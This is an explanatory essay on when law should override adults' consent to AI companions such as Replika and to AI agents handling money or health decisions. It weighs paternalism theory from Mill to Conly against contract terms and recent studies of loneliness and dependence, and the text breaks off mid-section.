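# When the law should limit adults' consent to AI companions and AI decision-makers

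## What does it mean for the law to override consent to an AI companion or decision-maker?

The law usually holds adults to what they agree to. People buy bad cars, lend money to unreliable relatives and refuse sensible operations, and courts do not intervene. In far fewer cases, though, an adult's agreement does not settle the matter. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin's 1971 essay *Paternalism* lists some of these exceptions. An employer who breaks a safety statute cannot argue in defence that the worker accepted the risk, and a killer cannot argue that the victim consented. Legislators and legal scholars are now asking whether there should also be exceptions for two newer kinds of agreement: taking an AI system as a friend or lover, and letting one make decisions about money or health.

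### Two ordinary agreements

Someone might pay every month for an AI partner on Replika, an app that dates from 2017. Replika advertises "the AI friend to do life with" and says it has more than 42 million users worldwide. Since a 2026 rebuild, the companion can make video calls as a lifelike avatar. Mozilla's *Replika* (2024), a review of the app, reported that users could buy an upgrade that changed the companion's status to romantic partner and unlocked new topics and voice calls.

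Legally, this subscriber has agreed to something close to a magazine subscription. Under Replika's *Refund Policy*, which customers accept when they sign up, the subscription renews automatically until the customer cancels, and every purchase is final. The company will not refund the unused part of a billing period because it counts a digital service as used from the moment access begins. Customers who subscribed through Apple or Google must ask those companies for a refund, rather than the companion's maker.

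A Replika subscriber's contract is with Luka, Inc., the company that develops the app. The companion cannot be a party to the contract because it cannot own money, owe a duty or answer a lawsuit. Replying to a worried reviewer in Apple's App Store, Luka wrote that Replika is "a programmed AI, not a real person" and cannot have feelings. The subscriber is attached to a character, but their legal relationship is with a Provider, the company that offers the AI system. This matters when the Provider changes the product. The 2026 rebuild gave Replika a new memory architecture, avatars and voices, but subscribers who had grown fond of the old version had signed up for a service, not for that particular personality.

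The other case is someone who lets an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks as well as answering questions, spend their money and steer their medical care. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, offers personal agents called Dots. Its *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), published on 13 November, announced a way for these agents to pay shops without seeing the user's card details, at first only for American subscribers to the Pro plan. For now the user approves each purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint, but that may change. The technology journalist Chandra Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time.

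OpenAI's contract already lets users delegate more to agents than the wallet does. Under its *Service terms* (2026), updated on the day of the launch, users decide what "access, authority, and instructions" to give their agents and are responsible for whatever the agents do, including every transaction. Users must supervise their agents, watch their accounts and take up any errors with the bank or payment provider themselves. OpenAI also states that it does not intend its services for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Someone who lets an agent choose between two treatments has therefore accepted the consequences of a use that OpenAI says it did not intend.

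If the agent makes a mistake, the user can claim little compensation. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to people outside Europe, offer its services "as is" and cap its liability at $100 or the amount the user paid for the service over the previous twelve months, whichever is greater. Disputes go to private arbitration unless the user opts out within 30 days. If an agent misdirected $20,000, its user could therefore bear nearly all of the loss.

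Yet OpenAI acknowledges in the same document that some countries and states do not allow such limits on liability, and that its terms do not override mandatory local law on cancelling a subscription. In both cases, a legislature has already decided that the user's agreement is not final.

### How many adults this concerns

Here, an AI companion is a chatbot designed or used for a continuing friendly, romantic or supportive relationship, which includes general-purpose chatbots used this way. *AI Chatbots* (2026), from the Virginia legislature's technology advisory body, the Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), starts with a narrower definition that covers only products designed and marketed for emotional support or social interaction. It concludes that this definition is of little use for policy because people also form attachments to general-purpose chatbots. It cites the UK's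 AI Security Institute, which found that only 5% of people who turned to AI for emotional support had used a chatbot marketed for companionship. A law aimed only at Replika and its direct competitors would therefore miss most of the adults who use AI for emotional support.

In a February 2026 survey of US adults, 10% said they use chatbots for emotional support or advice, 4% for companionship and 20% for medical advice, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that adults under 30 are about twice as likely as adults overall to get emotional support from chatbots.

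Higher estimates need some care. JCOTS gives a combined figure of 14% for companionship and emotional support, apparently by adding Pew's two figures, which would double-count anyone who uses a chatbot for both. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports that 27% of adults use AI for "social, emotional and personal purposes", but that includes people who chat with an AI for amusement. A third of that 27%, or about 9% of adults, consider their AI a friend. This is close to Pew's figure for emotional support, although the questions were different.

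Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) also suggests that the two cases often involve the same person. In its survey, 67% of these users had consulted their AI about health and lifestyle and 41% about finances. The sample was an online panel with about 1,000 such users, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the overlap.

### Consent, capacity and delegation

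Consent is legally valid agreement. The person must be able to decide, must have some idea of what they are agreeing to, and must not be forced. Contract law requires very little proof of this. Using ChatGPT counts as accepting OpenAI's terms, and courts generally hold people to terms they never read. Medicine requires more, since a doctor must explain a treatment and its risks before the patient's consent is valid. The person with the AI agent has therefore already consented to OpenAI's terms and will still have to give the surgeon informed consent. The agent may influence that decision, but the surgeon must get the consent from the patient.

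Legal capacity is the ability to make a binding decision. Children lack much of it, but the law presumes that adults have it until someone shows otherwise. Capacity can vary with the decision, so a man with early dementia may have the capacity to take out a phone contract but not to remortgage his house. Loneliness, infatuation and poor judgement do not remove capacity. Most people who pay for an AI partner have full capacity, which makes overriding their choice a hard question.

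When the law overrides consent, it matters whether it makes an act void or voidable. A void act never has legal effect. If one partner is already married to someone else, the wedding produces no marriage, even if both partners want one. A voidable act stands until the protected person has it set aside, and American law generally treats a contract this way when one party was too ill to understand it. Suppose a court found something wrong with the way Luka sells romantic subscriptions. If the contracts were voidable, unhappy subscribers could get out and satisfied ones could stay. If the contracts were void, satisfied subscribers would also lose theirs, along with the right to hold Luka to its promises.

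Delegation means authorising an AI system to make or carry out decisions on one's behalf. The law of agency grew up around human agents such as brokers, lawyers and relatives who hold a power of attorney, a document authorising them to act for someone in legal, financial or medical matters. A human agent owes duties and can be taken to court for breaking them, but software cannot. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions* summarises an argument by the legal scholar Noam Kolt that the usual tools for keeping agents honest (incentives, monitoring, enforcement) fail when the agent works at a pace and volume that no human could match. Kolt would divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users according to who is able to prevent and remedy the harm. OpenAI's terms put responsibility on the user, so any law that shifted part of it back to the provider would, to that extent,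 override what the user agreed to.

### From a notice to a ban

When the law overrides consent, it usually does something milder than prohibition. The table lists the kinds of limit from mildest to strictest. Its older examples come from Dworkin's list, and most of the newer ones come from JCOTS.

| Kind of limit | Effect on the user's agreement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The user agrees with more information | US state bills that make a chatbot's operator disclose, at intervals, that it is not human |
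| Delay or reminders | The user has a moment to reconsider | A proposed break reminder every two hours, for adults as well as minors |
| Caps | The user can agree only up to a point | A maximum rate of interest on loans |
| Duties on the Provider | The company must take care whatever the user accepted | New York's rule that companion operators make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts |
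| Non-waivable rights | The user keeps a protection even after signing it away | A statutory right to cancel that no contract can remove |
| Refusal to enforce or recognise | The agreement carries no weight in court | A contract of lifelong servitude |
| Outright ban | The user cannot lawfully get the thing at all | Laws forbidding various forms of gambling |

The order is rough because a cap set low enough works as a ban, and a heavy duty of care can have the same effect if the Provider decides that a feature is no longer worth the legal risk. Some measures fall between the rows. JCOTS, for instance, suggests that chatbots have romantic and sexual conversation off by default and that adults create an account to turn it on. Adults who want these conversations can still have them, but they must make a deliberate choice, and the company knows who made it.

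Refusal to recognise is the hardest of these to rank. It belongs near the top because it strips an agreement of all legal force, but it can leave daily life almost unchanged. A man may hold a wedding with his Replika companion, but a registrar will not record a marriage. Someone may also follow an AI system's advice on every bill and prescription without breaking any law. The limit applies only when they ask a bank or hospital to take instructions from the system as though it were their appointed representative.

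### Whom the limit binds

Paternalism is restricting a person's choice for that person's own good, and Dworkin divides it by whose freedom is restricted. Pure paternalism restricts the people the law is trying to protect, as when it makes passengers wear seat belts. Impure paternalism restricts one group to protect another. For example, licensing rules restrict doctors to protect patients, and a ban on making cigarettes would restrict manufacturers to protect smokers.

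Most rules on AI are of the impure kind, meaning they restrict someone other than the person they protect. The state laws that JCOTS surveys require operators to make disclosures, follow a protocol when a user seems suicidal and file reports. The attorney general enforces these duties against the operator, and adults face no fine for heavy use of a companion.

Dworkin argues that such rules are paternalistic, unlike pollution laws, which merely stop companies from harming people. People who live beside a polluting factory cannot avoid the fumes, but smokers can stop buying cigarettes, so the harm from smoking "requires, so to speak, the active cooperation of the victim". A cigarette manufacturer can fairly reply that no customer is complaining. Dworkin also suggests that impure paternalism may need stronger reasons than pure paternalism, because some people lose liberty without even the consolation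 that it is for their own good.

That may carry over to AI only in part. The party that loses liberty here is typically a company such as Luka, and losing a line of revenue seems less serious than losing control of one's private life. But users lose something too. If a state stopped companies from selling romantic chatbots, an adult who wanted one would have to go without, even though no customer would be breaking the law. The reply that nobody is complaining also assumes that customers understand what they are cooperating with. It is weaker where a provider has misled them or designed the product to be hard to leave. Soft paternalism covers those cases because it allows intervention only when a choice is not fully voluntary. Hard paternalism would also override an informed and voluntary choice.

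Limits on delegation can restrict the very person they are meant to protect. Suppose a woman signs a document naming an AI system as her health-care agent, to make medical decisions for her if she no longer can, and the law does not recognise it. The law has taken a power from her for her own protection, which is close to pure paternalism.

But it need not be the only reason. Doctors have to rely on such documents, so they have their own interest in knowing that an accountable person stands behind the instructions. Pomona College class notes on Dworkin's essay add that members of a society may not want to take part in enforcing wicked contracts, a reason that would hold even for someone who rejected paternalism altogether.

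Dworkin found pure examples of paternalistic laws hard to find, since supporters of almost any statute can offer several reasons for it. Rhode Island's Supreme Court upheld a motorcycle helmet law partly because injured riders might end up living at public expense. Dworkin thought that reasoning "very dubious". A legislature could easily use it to justify restricting AI companions, because almost any private unhappiness eventually costs the public something.

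## When is it justified to restrict an adult's choice for their own good?

If lawmakers cannot rely on the public cost of private unhappiness to justify a restriction, they have to ask whether a person's own good is ever reason enough. Consider a 70-year-old man whose wife died four years ago and who spends most evenings talking to an AI companion. He knows that it is software and that a company charges him for it. Friends have offered to introduce him to women his age, but he declined because he prefers the companion to dating. The usual reasons for stepping in don't apply, since he is healthy in body and mind, nobody has lied to him, and nobody depends on him.

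### The unsafe bridge and the slave contract

Most arguments about paternalism begin with the English philosopher John Stuart Mill. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, a rule now known as the harm principle. Dworkin points out that the principle makes two claims: that preventing harm to others sometimes justifies compulsion, and that the person's own good never does. Hardly anyone disputes the first claim, so the debate is about the second.

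Mill thought other people may advise a person, argue with him and even avoid him. A widower's daughter may tell him that he should get out more, but she may not use the law to make him do so.

Mill allowed two exceptions. In one, an official sees a man about to cross an unsafe bridge and has no time to warn him. The official may seize the man and turn him back because, Mill reasoned, liberty means doing what one wants, and the man does not want to fall into the river. But if falling is only a risk, the official may warn the man but must let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious, or in a state of "excitement or absorption" that prevents him from thinking properly. Someone who talks to an AI companion for ten hours a day and forgets to eat might fit that last description, but someone who closes the app at eleven and goes to bed does not.

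The same reasoning lets the state require a warning label on poison, since no buyer can wish not to know what is in the bottle. It also easily justifies a notice that a chatbot is not human. But the widower already knows this, and Mill's reason for telling him once does not justify telling him every evening.

The other exception is a contract to become a slave, which most countries treated as void. Mill argued that society leaves people's choices alone because a choice is evidence that the chooser finds the result desirable, or at least bearable. Someone who sells himself into slavery gives up all later choices, so the fact that he remains a slave doesn't show that he finds it bearable. Mill thought this reasoning applied well beyond slavery, and wrote that perhaps only contracts about money should offer no way out. The Prussian thinker Wilhelm von Humboldt held that either spouse should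 be able to end a marriage simply by declaring the wish to. Mill largely agreed about the law, but thought that a person who leaves still has moral duties to a spouse who relied on the promise, and to any children.

The widower owes his companion no such duties, because software has no plans that his leaving could ruin. His contract with the company is about money, and he can cancel it this month. Mill's argument would start to apply if the app made leaving nearly impossible, and research on the apps is needed to find out whether they do.

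Mill was less sure how the law should treat people who profit from others' weaknesses. He thought it had to tolerate gambling but could not decide whether it also had to tolerate the owner of a gambling house. He was firmer about alcohol. He argued that society needs sellers because many people drink sensibly, but that the sellers' interest in encouraging drunkenness is "a real evil" and justifies restrictions on them that would otherwise infringe liberty. A company that earns more when lonely people spend longer with its AI companion is in much the same position as those sellers. On Mill's principles, the law may regulate how the company sells the companion but must not restrict the adults who use it.

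### How voluntary a choice must be

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg developed the bridge example into a general theory. His *Legal Paternalism* describes the principle of that name as justifying state coercion to protect people from harming themselves or, at the extreme, to guide them towards their own good "whether they like it or not". As Richard Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg held that harm to oneself is never a good reason for a criminal ban if the choice is voluntary enough, and always a good reason if the choice falls substantially short of that.

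Soft paternalism lets an official hold a man back from a dangerous bridge long enough to find out whether he knows it is dangerous. If he knows and still wants to cross, the official has to let him. *Liberty-Limiting Principles and Justifications for Law*, a set of teaching notes on Feinberg, lists misinformation, neurosis and clouded judgement among the things that can make a choice involuntary. The official's job is to look for these, not to judge whether crossing is wise.

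In *Harm to Self* (1986), Feinberg treated voluntariness as a matter of degree. The riskier a choice is, and the harder its harm is to reverse, the more voluntary it has to be before the law should let it stand. Someone who subscribes to an app for a month while tired and lonely has chosen voluntarily enough, because the likely loss is a month's fee. If the same person, in the same mood, tried to hand over their life savings, Feinberg would want to know much more, including whether anyone was pressuring them and whether they would still want to next week.

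The widower passes this test, since he understands the product, pays by the month and can stop. But small, reversible choices can add up to a result that is hard to reverse. One month with the companion does him little harm. After ten years, the friends who used to invite him out may have stopped asking. He never decides to spend ten years with it, so there is no single decision to test. Feinberg's standard might support asking him now and then whether he wants to continue. It would also support much more care in selling to a man who buried his wife last week.

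Critics doubt that anyone can test voluntariness neutrally. The legal scholar Thaddeus Pope argues that Feinberg stretched soft paternalism to cover limits that are really hard paternalism. The teaching notes suggest how this could happen. On Feinberg's view, some risks are so unreasonable that one may presume the person did not take them voluntarily. An official who found the widower's preference bizarre could then presume it was involuntary, with no evidence beyond the preference itself. The philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau once accepted Feinberg's case, but wrote in *Liberalism and Paternalism* (2005) that he was "now less sure".

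Spector (2006), in *A Contractarian Approach to Unconscionability*, reports a related worry from the legal scholar Anthony Kronman that we can't say whether a seller who hides valuable information from a buyer violates the buyer's liberty until we decide which ways of taking advantage are fair. An AI companion that sounded hurt whenever its user said goodnight would raise the same problem, because whether the user stays voluntarily depends partly on whether this counts as charm or pressure.

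### Predictable mistakes

In *Against Autonomy*, the philosopher Sarah Conly gives up trying to separate voluntary from involuntary choices. She argues that most people "sort of know" the facts that matter to them. A motorcyclist who refuses a helmet has heard about the risk but may never have vividly imagined life after a serious injury.

Her case for hard paternalism begins with the traditional reason for valuing autonomy, which is that people are rational and well suited to running their own lives. But psychologists and behavioural economists have found that people reason badly in predictable ways. The Future of Freedom Foundation, in a critical review of the book, accepts this much and lists some of the errors: people discount the future too heavily, underrate the risks they face and favour evidence that confirms what they already think.

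Conly argues that education and higher prices do too little to correct such mistakes. When she wrote, about 20% of American adults still smoked, and she thought most of them probably wished they did not. She therefore wants the state to take bad options away by banning cigarettes and trans fats, shrinking restaurant portions and limiting personal debt. She compares this to grabbing the arm of someone who has ignored a warning and is about to drink antifreeze, believing it is a sports drink. She sees no natural limit to this kind of help and would judge it only by whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, including how people feel about losing the choice.

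Conly's paternalism may let the widower keep his companion, depending on what he wants from it. A review published as *Against autonomy* (2014) describes her paternalism as covering means only, so government helps people reach their goals but does not choose the goals for them. If the widower wants quiet company in the evenings, the app is a sensible way to get it. If he hopes to marry again but keeps putting off a first date because the companion is easier, he is making the kind of mistake Conly has in mind. *Moral Paternalism* (Conly, 2018) also considers people's interest in living by their own moral values. On that view it would also matter if he believed he owed his weekends to his grandchildren and kept spending them on the app.

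A ban would apply to these men alike. To apply Conly's test, legislators would have to estimate how many users are like each of them. The antifreeze case is also a poor guide to the widower's, because he knows what he is choosing.

Dworkin, reviewing *Against Autonomy*, points to people who knowingly give up health or years of life for something they value more, such as cancer patients who refuse chemotherapy to stay fertile. Competent patients have an absolute right to refuse treatment, even when refusing will harm them. Dworkin doubts that anyone who counts only consequences can justify that right. This is a serious difficulty for extending Conly's argument to AI companions, because a legal system that lets adults refuse a life-saving blood transfusion cannot easily insist that they seek human partners.

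### Refusing to enforce a bargain

Contract law limits choices less directly, because a court can decline to hold people to what they signed. In *Paternalism and the Law of Contracts* (1983), Kronman argues that no single reason explains all such limits. He defended some, such as warranties that buyers cannot waive, mainly as efficient or as a fair way to distribute costs, so justifying them does not require an appeal to the buyer's own good.

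Other limits let people leave commitments they have made. A court may make a worker who quits pay damages, but it will not order the worker back to the job, and spouses cannot sign away the right to divorce. Here Kronman distinguished disappointment, in which a person still wants the same thing but did not get it, from regret, in which the person has changed and now wants something else. He thought people could lose their self-respect if the law bound them for life to the wishes of an earlier self. Cooling-off periods instead give people time to recover their judgement after haste or passion has clouded it.

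Rules like these would help the widower without restricting what he does now. If he meets someone in six years and his wishes change, a non-waivable right to cancel would let him leave, even though the companion has not disappointed him. A cooling-off period would help if he had bought a lifetime subscription at two in the morning on his wedding anniversary.

Duncan Kennedy, another contract scholar, thinks judges should not have to find some incapacity before intervening, because the basis of paternalism is "empathy or love". His view would allow a judge to intervene on behalf of a widower of sound mind. But empathy could also persuade the judge not to intervene, because a judge who imagined the widower's evenings might conclude that the AI companion was the best part of them.

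The philosopher Seana Shiffrin argues that courts may refuse to enforce wicked contracts because they do not want to take part in them. Her 2000 article *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation*, as quoted by Spector, says that a person acts paternalistically when they substitute their own judgement or action for someone else's, on a matter that is the other person's to control, because they think their own judgement is better. Doing nothing can be paternalistic if it has that motive, but a refusal to help can have a different one. A friend may refuse to buy cigarettes for a smoker because she does not want to contribute to the addiction, even if she knows that someone else will buy them. Similarly, a judge can refuse to assist exploitation without claiming to know the victim's interests better than the victim does.

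If a company sold the widower a ten-year "marriage" package at a ruinous price and sued him when he stopped paying, then on Shiffrin's reasoning the judge could refuse to enforce the contract without judging whether a man should love software. But Shiffrin describes unconscionability, the doctrine that lets courts refuse to enforce such contracts, as only a defense. Victims can resist enforcement, but they cannot claim damages or recover what they have already paid. Since a renewing subscription takes the money before any dispute begins, this protection would come too late for many Replika customers. Shiffrin's argument also gives no reason to ban a product that people are glad to pay for.

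Spector doubts that the argument works even as a shield. If a customer agreed freely and with full information, it is hard to say what is unfair about the deal, and even if something is, the customer's consent may relieve the judge of responsibility for it. Spector would instead treat grossly unequal terms as evidence that something went wrong when the parties made the contract. The objection is strong where consent is real, as with the widower's consent to the companion itself, but weaker for a clause deep in the terms of service that he accepted without reading.

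### A public interest in relationships

The arguments so far concern the widower's own good. In *AI Companions and Family Law*, the family-law scholar Clare Huntington argues that the public has a stake as well. Although people tend to think of close relationships as private, the state already has rules on marriage, divorce, child neglect and violence between partners. She argues that it has these rules because stable relationships keep people healthy, employed and able to take part in democracy, while abusive ones do damage that society pays for. Huntington extends this public interest to AI companions because users feel that they are in a relationship. She accepts that the software feels nothing in return, but users become attached and can therefore get hurt. The company holds most of the power here, and a decision not to regulate leaves that imbalance in place.

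The same interest could give the state a reason to encourage companions, if they ease loneliness. New York already does. Its Office for the Aging gives older people free AI companions, through a programme that began with 900 devices and now has a $700,000 line in the state budget. The widower is the sort of person the programme is meant for. Huntington's *The Impact of AI Companions on Family Law* (2026) still treats it as an open question whether government should promote or discourage AI companionship.

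The comparison with family law also shows how little the state usually intervenes in adults' relationships. Only a minority of American states explicitly regulate emotional abuse between partners, although survivors often say it does more harm than physical assault. Huntington explains that emotional abuse is hard to define and prove, and that laws against it can conflict with free speech. Even civil laws on partner violence let adult survivors decide whether to seek protection and when to end it.

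In Columbia Law School's interview *Professor Clare Huntington ’96 on AI Companions*, Huntington says family law gives adults "wide latitude to consent to all kinds of relationships". Her example is a companion called "Possessive Boyfriend", whose behaviour matches the National Domestic Violence Hotline's list of warning signs. She objects to selling it to a 13-year-old but accepts that an adult might choose it. For adults she suggests lighter measures, such as warning labels and pop-up messages that direct users at risk of self-harm to help. She would be stricter with chatbots sold as therapists, because the state already licenses people who charge for therapy, though not friends who listen for free.

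Huntington's argument gives the state a reason to take an interest in the widower's companion, but not enough reason to take it away from him. Family law offers benefits to people who marry but does not penalise those who stay single. A man who would rather read than date breaks no rule, and it is hard to see why the law should treat him differently if he would rather talk to a chatbot.

### Who knows best, and who bears the cost

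One objection to paternalism is that an official knows less about a person's life than that person does. As Dworkin reads him, Mill claimed only that each person cares most about his own well-being and knows his own feelings and circumstances best, not that people are the best judges of their own interests, as is often supposed. Conly replies that an official who does not feel the temptation may see more clearly where a habit leads.

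Both have a point, but about different facts. A regulator with access to a company's records can find out how many users tried to cancel and gave up, which no single user can know. But it can't find out what the widower's evenings at home are like. That favours rules about how companies build and sell companions over rules about how people spend their evenings.

Restricting adults' choices for their own good can also insult them. Shiffrin thinks paternalism shows too little respect for capable adults, and *Against Paternalism*, an essay replying to Conly, argues that respect means taking people's rights and autonomy seriously as well as their welfare. Conly answers that estimating someone's abilities accurately is not disrespectful, especially when everyone shares the weakness. Dworkin is not persuaded, pointing out that democracies let badly informed people vote. He thinks people who are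 bad at planning their lives should usually be free to plan them too.

Dworkin's own early essay, which Spector discusses, offers a better reply to the charge of insult. Rational people know that they are sometimes weak, so they would agree in advance to some limits, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. Dworkin compares this to taking out insurance against decisions that are far-reaching, dangerous and irreversible. Such limits carry out people's own judgement. The widower might well want protection from a contract he could never leave, but he would hardly want it from the companion. Spector objects that this test of advance agreement fails for contracts, because the company on the other side would never have agreed to the limit. Spector would instead ask which general rules people would choose before they knew which side of a bargain they would be on.

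A restriction also burdens some people more than others. Mill made this point about alcohol taxes, which penalise a rich drinker but amount to prohibition for a poor one. He also opposed limiting the number of pubs to reduce temptation, because it treated working people as children. A ban on AI companions would barely affect a man with a wife and a busy social life, but a disabled woman who seldom leaves her flat, or a widower whose friends have died, might lose their only conversation of the day.

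Supporters of restriction can answer that the same people have the most to lose from an exploitative company. Huntington acknowledges that family law interventions have often harmed poor families and families of colour, but thinks rules on companions largely avoid this problem because they constrain companies rather than families. That addresses the worry about policing, but not the loss to users if a company withdraws its companion.

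Conly would count that loss, but she adds up benefits and losses across everyone, so small benefits to many users could outweigh a severe loss to a few isolated ones. It would be fairer to look first for measures that take little or nothing from contented users. A rule that makes cancelling easy takes nothing from the widower, whereas a tax that doubled the price of his subscription could make the companion unaffordable if he lives on a small pension.

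## Do AI companions harm the adults who choose them, or make it hard to leave?

Lawmakers need to know both whether AI companions harm the adults who choose them and whether those adults are free to stop, because the two findings would support different laws. A tax on companions makes sense only if using them does people harm, while a rule that makes cancelling easy helps only users who want to leave and find it difficult. Stopping people who knowingly accept the harm would be hard paternalism, but barring an app from keeping users through pressure or trickery would require only soft paternalism.

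Researchers have studied whether AI companions harm users much more than whether users find it hard to leave. The results on harm seem to conflict, with some studies finding that companions relieve loneliness and others that users end up lonelier. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how long the studies lasted and whether the researchers or the users decided how much time to spend with the chatbot.

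### Relief after a conversation, little change after a month

The best evidence in companions' favour comes from experiments on loneliness. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, measured how lonely people felt before and after talking to an AI companion, talking to another person, watching YouTube videos or doing nothing. The companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person did, more than the videos did, and more than people predicted. In another experiment, a companion kept reducing participants' loneliness throughout a week of use. They also compared an empathetic companion with a chatbot that offered help without empathy, and concluded that the companion worked mainly because users felt heard.

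These experiments can show causation because the researchers controlled what each participant talked to. A legislature that restricted companions would be taking away something that gives people relief for at least an evening. But a week is too short to show whether the relief lasts, or whether people come to need it.

Two larger trials ran for four weeks. In one, Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Over the month, participants became very slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less with other people. We can learn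 little about the chatbot's effect from either change, because every group used it and the time of year might explain both.

The random assignment does support some conclusions about design. People assigned to discuss personal matters ended the month a little lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent on the chatbot. Voice users were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, once the researchers adjusted for time spent. That comparison is somewhat less clear because voice users also talked for longer, and the advantage faded among those who talked longest. All these differences were small, with gaps in loneliness of about 0.03 or 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4.

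Fang and colleagues' finding on heavy use matters more for regulation, but it is only a correlation. In every group, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day finished the month lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher for emotional dependence and problematic use. However, participants chose how long to use it. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which deals with the simplest alternative explanation, that lonely people talk more. The adjustment does not rule out that some people had a bad month and turned to the chatbot as a result. Use was also not very heavy compared with that of devoted companion users. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28.

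The other trial came closer to testing companionship itself. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how far a chatbot behaved as though it wanted a relationship with its user. They worked largely from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. They controlled the chatbot's warmth with a steering vector, an adjustment to a model's internal activity that strengthens or weakens a trait. At the warm end, the chatbot joked, expressed feelings and claimed life experiences, while at the cold end it was formal and distant.

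The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings. Participants talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday, some about emotional subjects and others about British policy. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation.

After a month, the people with warm chatbots had the same emotional health as those with cold ones, on a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing. The estimated difference was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of 0.05 either way, so the trial could have detected even a fairly small effect. Loneliness and social connection didn't change detectably either. The warm chatbots did improve people's mood straight after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the weeks. That fits with De Freitas's experiments. The lift in mood is real, but it doesn't seem to produce a lasting benefit.

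After a month, people who discussed emotional topics with the chatbot were slightly worse off than people who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they were no worse off than people who had talked to it only once, and the policy group had improved. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect a missed opportunity more than a direct harm, although they did not randomly assign people between the one-conversation study and the month-long one.

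Taken together, the trials give legislators little reason to restrict light use on grounds of harm.

### A year with a companion

Five or ten minutes of use a day for a month is not much like living with an AI partner. The only studies of long-term users are observational, and their findings are more negative.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 adults who used Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who were using the chatbots more intensely at the second survey, or confiding in them more, reported lower wellbeing, even after adjusting for their wellbeing a year earlier. They also spent less time with other people in person. Once the researchers took that into account, the remaining link was too weak to distinguish from chance. They conclude that chatbot use lowers wellbeing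 by displacing time with other people, not through the conversations themselves.

The effect through lost time with other people was small, about 0.02 standard deviations of wellbeing. It is also unclear whether the chatbot use or the lost company came first, since the researchers measured time spent with other people only in the second survey. Somebody who moved to a new city, lost touch with friends and then began talking to a chatbot every night would produce the same data. And 63% of the original participants did not return for the second survey, mostly because they had left the website that recruited them. Those who had been happier at the start, and those who had used the chatbots most intensely, were less likely to come back. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but they can't know what the missing people would have reported.

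An AI companion can also only displace human company that the user would otherwise have. The widower with few friends left was spending his evenings alone before he had a companion, so he may have little company to lose, whereas a man of 30 who stops seeing his friends does lose company. Zhang and colleagues say that what distinguishes these two kinds of user is an important unanswered question.

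In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a larger record, posts on the discussion site Reddit. They identified 3,451 people who had written about "my Replika" or "my Rep", and compared what these people posted anywhere on Reddit in the year before and the year after their first contribution to a Replika forum. The comparison groups were people from forums about ChatGPT and similar chatbots, people from forums about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who had not posted about AI assistants. The researchers matched Replika users with people in these groups who had posted in similar ways beforehand, then compared how much each group's posts changed.

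Yuan and colleagues found that after joining Replika, users wrote more of the language that the researchers' software associates with loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. But they call the effects mixed, because users also expressed more grief and wrote with more focus on other people. Some of the 18 companion users interviewed described emotional support and a chance to rehearse social situations, as well as over-reliance and withdrawal.

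Matching gets closer to causation than a simple survey does, but it cannot account for events that left no trace on Reddit. Someone who downloads Replika after a divorce they never posted about may already be getting worse. The researchers also found their users through posts written from January 2023 onwards, and in February 2023 Replika removed erotic role-play, which upset many users. Some of the distress may therefore come from losing a companion, or part of one, rather than from having one.

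The harm may also depend on the role the companion plays. In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extracted 8,207 accounts of interactions from 248,830 Reddit posts and sorted the companions into ten roles, including soulmate, philosopher and coach. They looked for six signs of behavioural addiction, such as anxiety after giving up the chatbot and repeated failures to quit. Romantic companions were often linked to using the chatbot to manage mood (38%) and to strong attachment (15%), but disruption to the rest of life was more common with coaches (25%) and guardians (19%). If that is right, a law aimed only at romantic chatbots would miss other companions that some users blame for damage to their relationships and plans.

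There are good reasons for caution, though. Agarwal and colleagues inferred the signs from what people wrote, without diagnosing anyone. People who are struggling may also be more likely to post. Some of those who posted may not have been adults, since over a quarter of the posts came from the Character.AI forum, where earlier researchers had studied teenagers.

Users' accounts suggest why cause and effect are hard to separate. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of the harms that accompany emotional dependence on companions, was sad about confiding in an AI because "it feels like I have no one else". The companion may have deepened that isolation, but it may also have been the only thing easing it.

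### Wanting a companion more and liking it less

Even if AI companions do little measurable harm, people who would be happier without them could still find it hard to leave. Mill assumed that people's choices show what they find bearable. Kirk and colleagues came close to testing this by measuring how much participants liked the chatbot separately from how much they wanted it.

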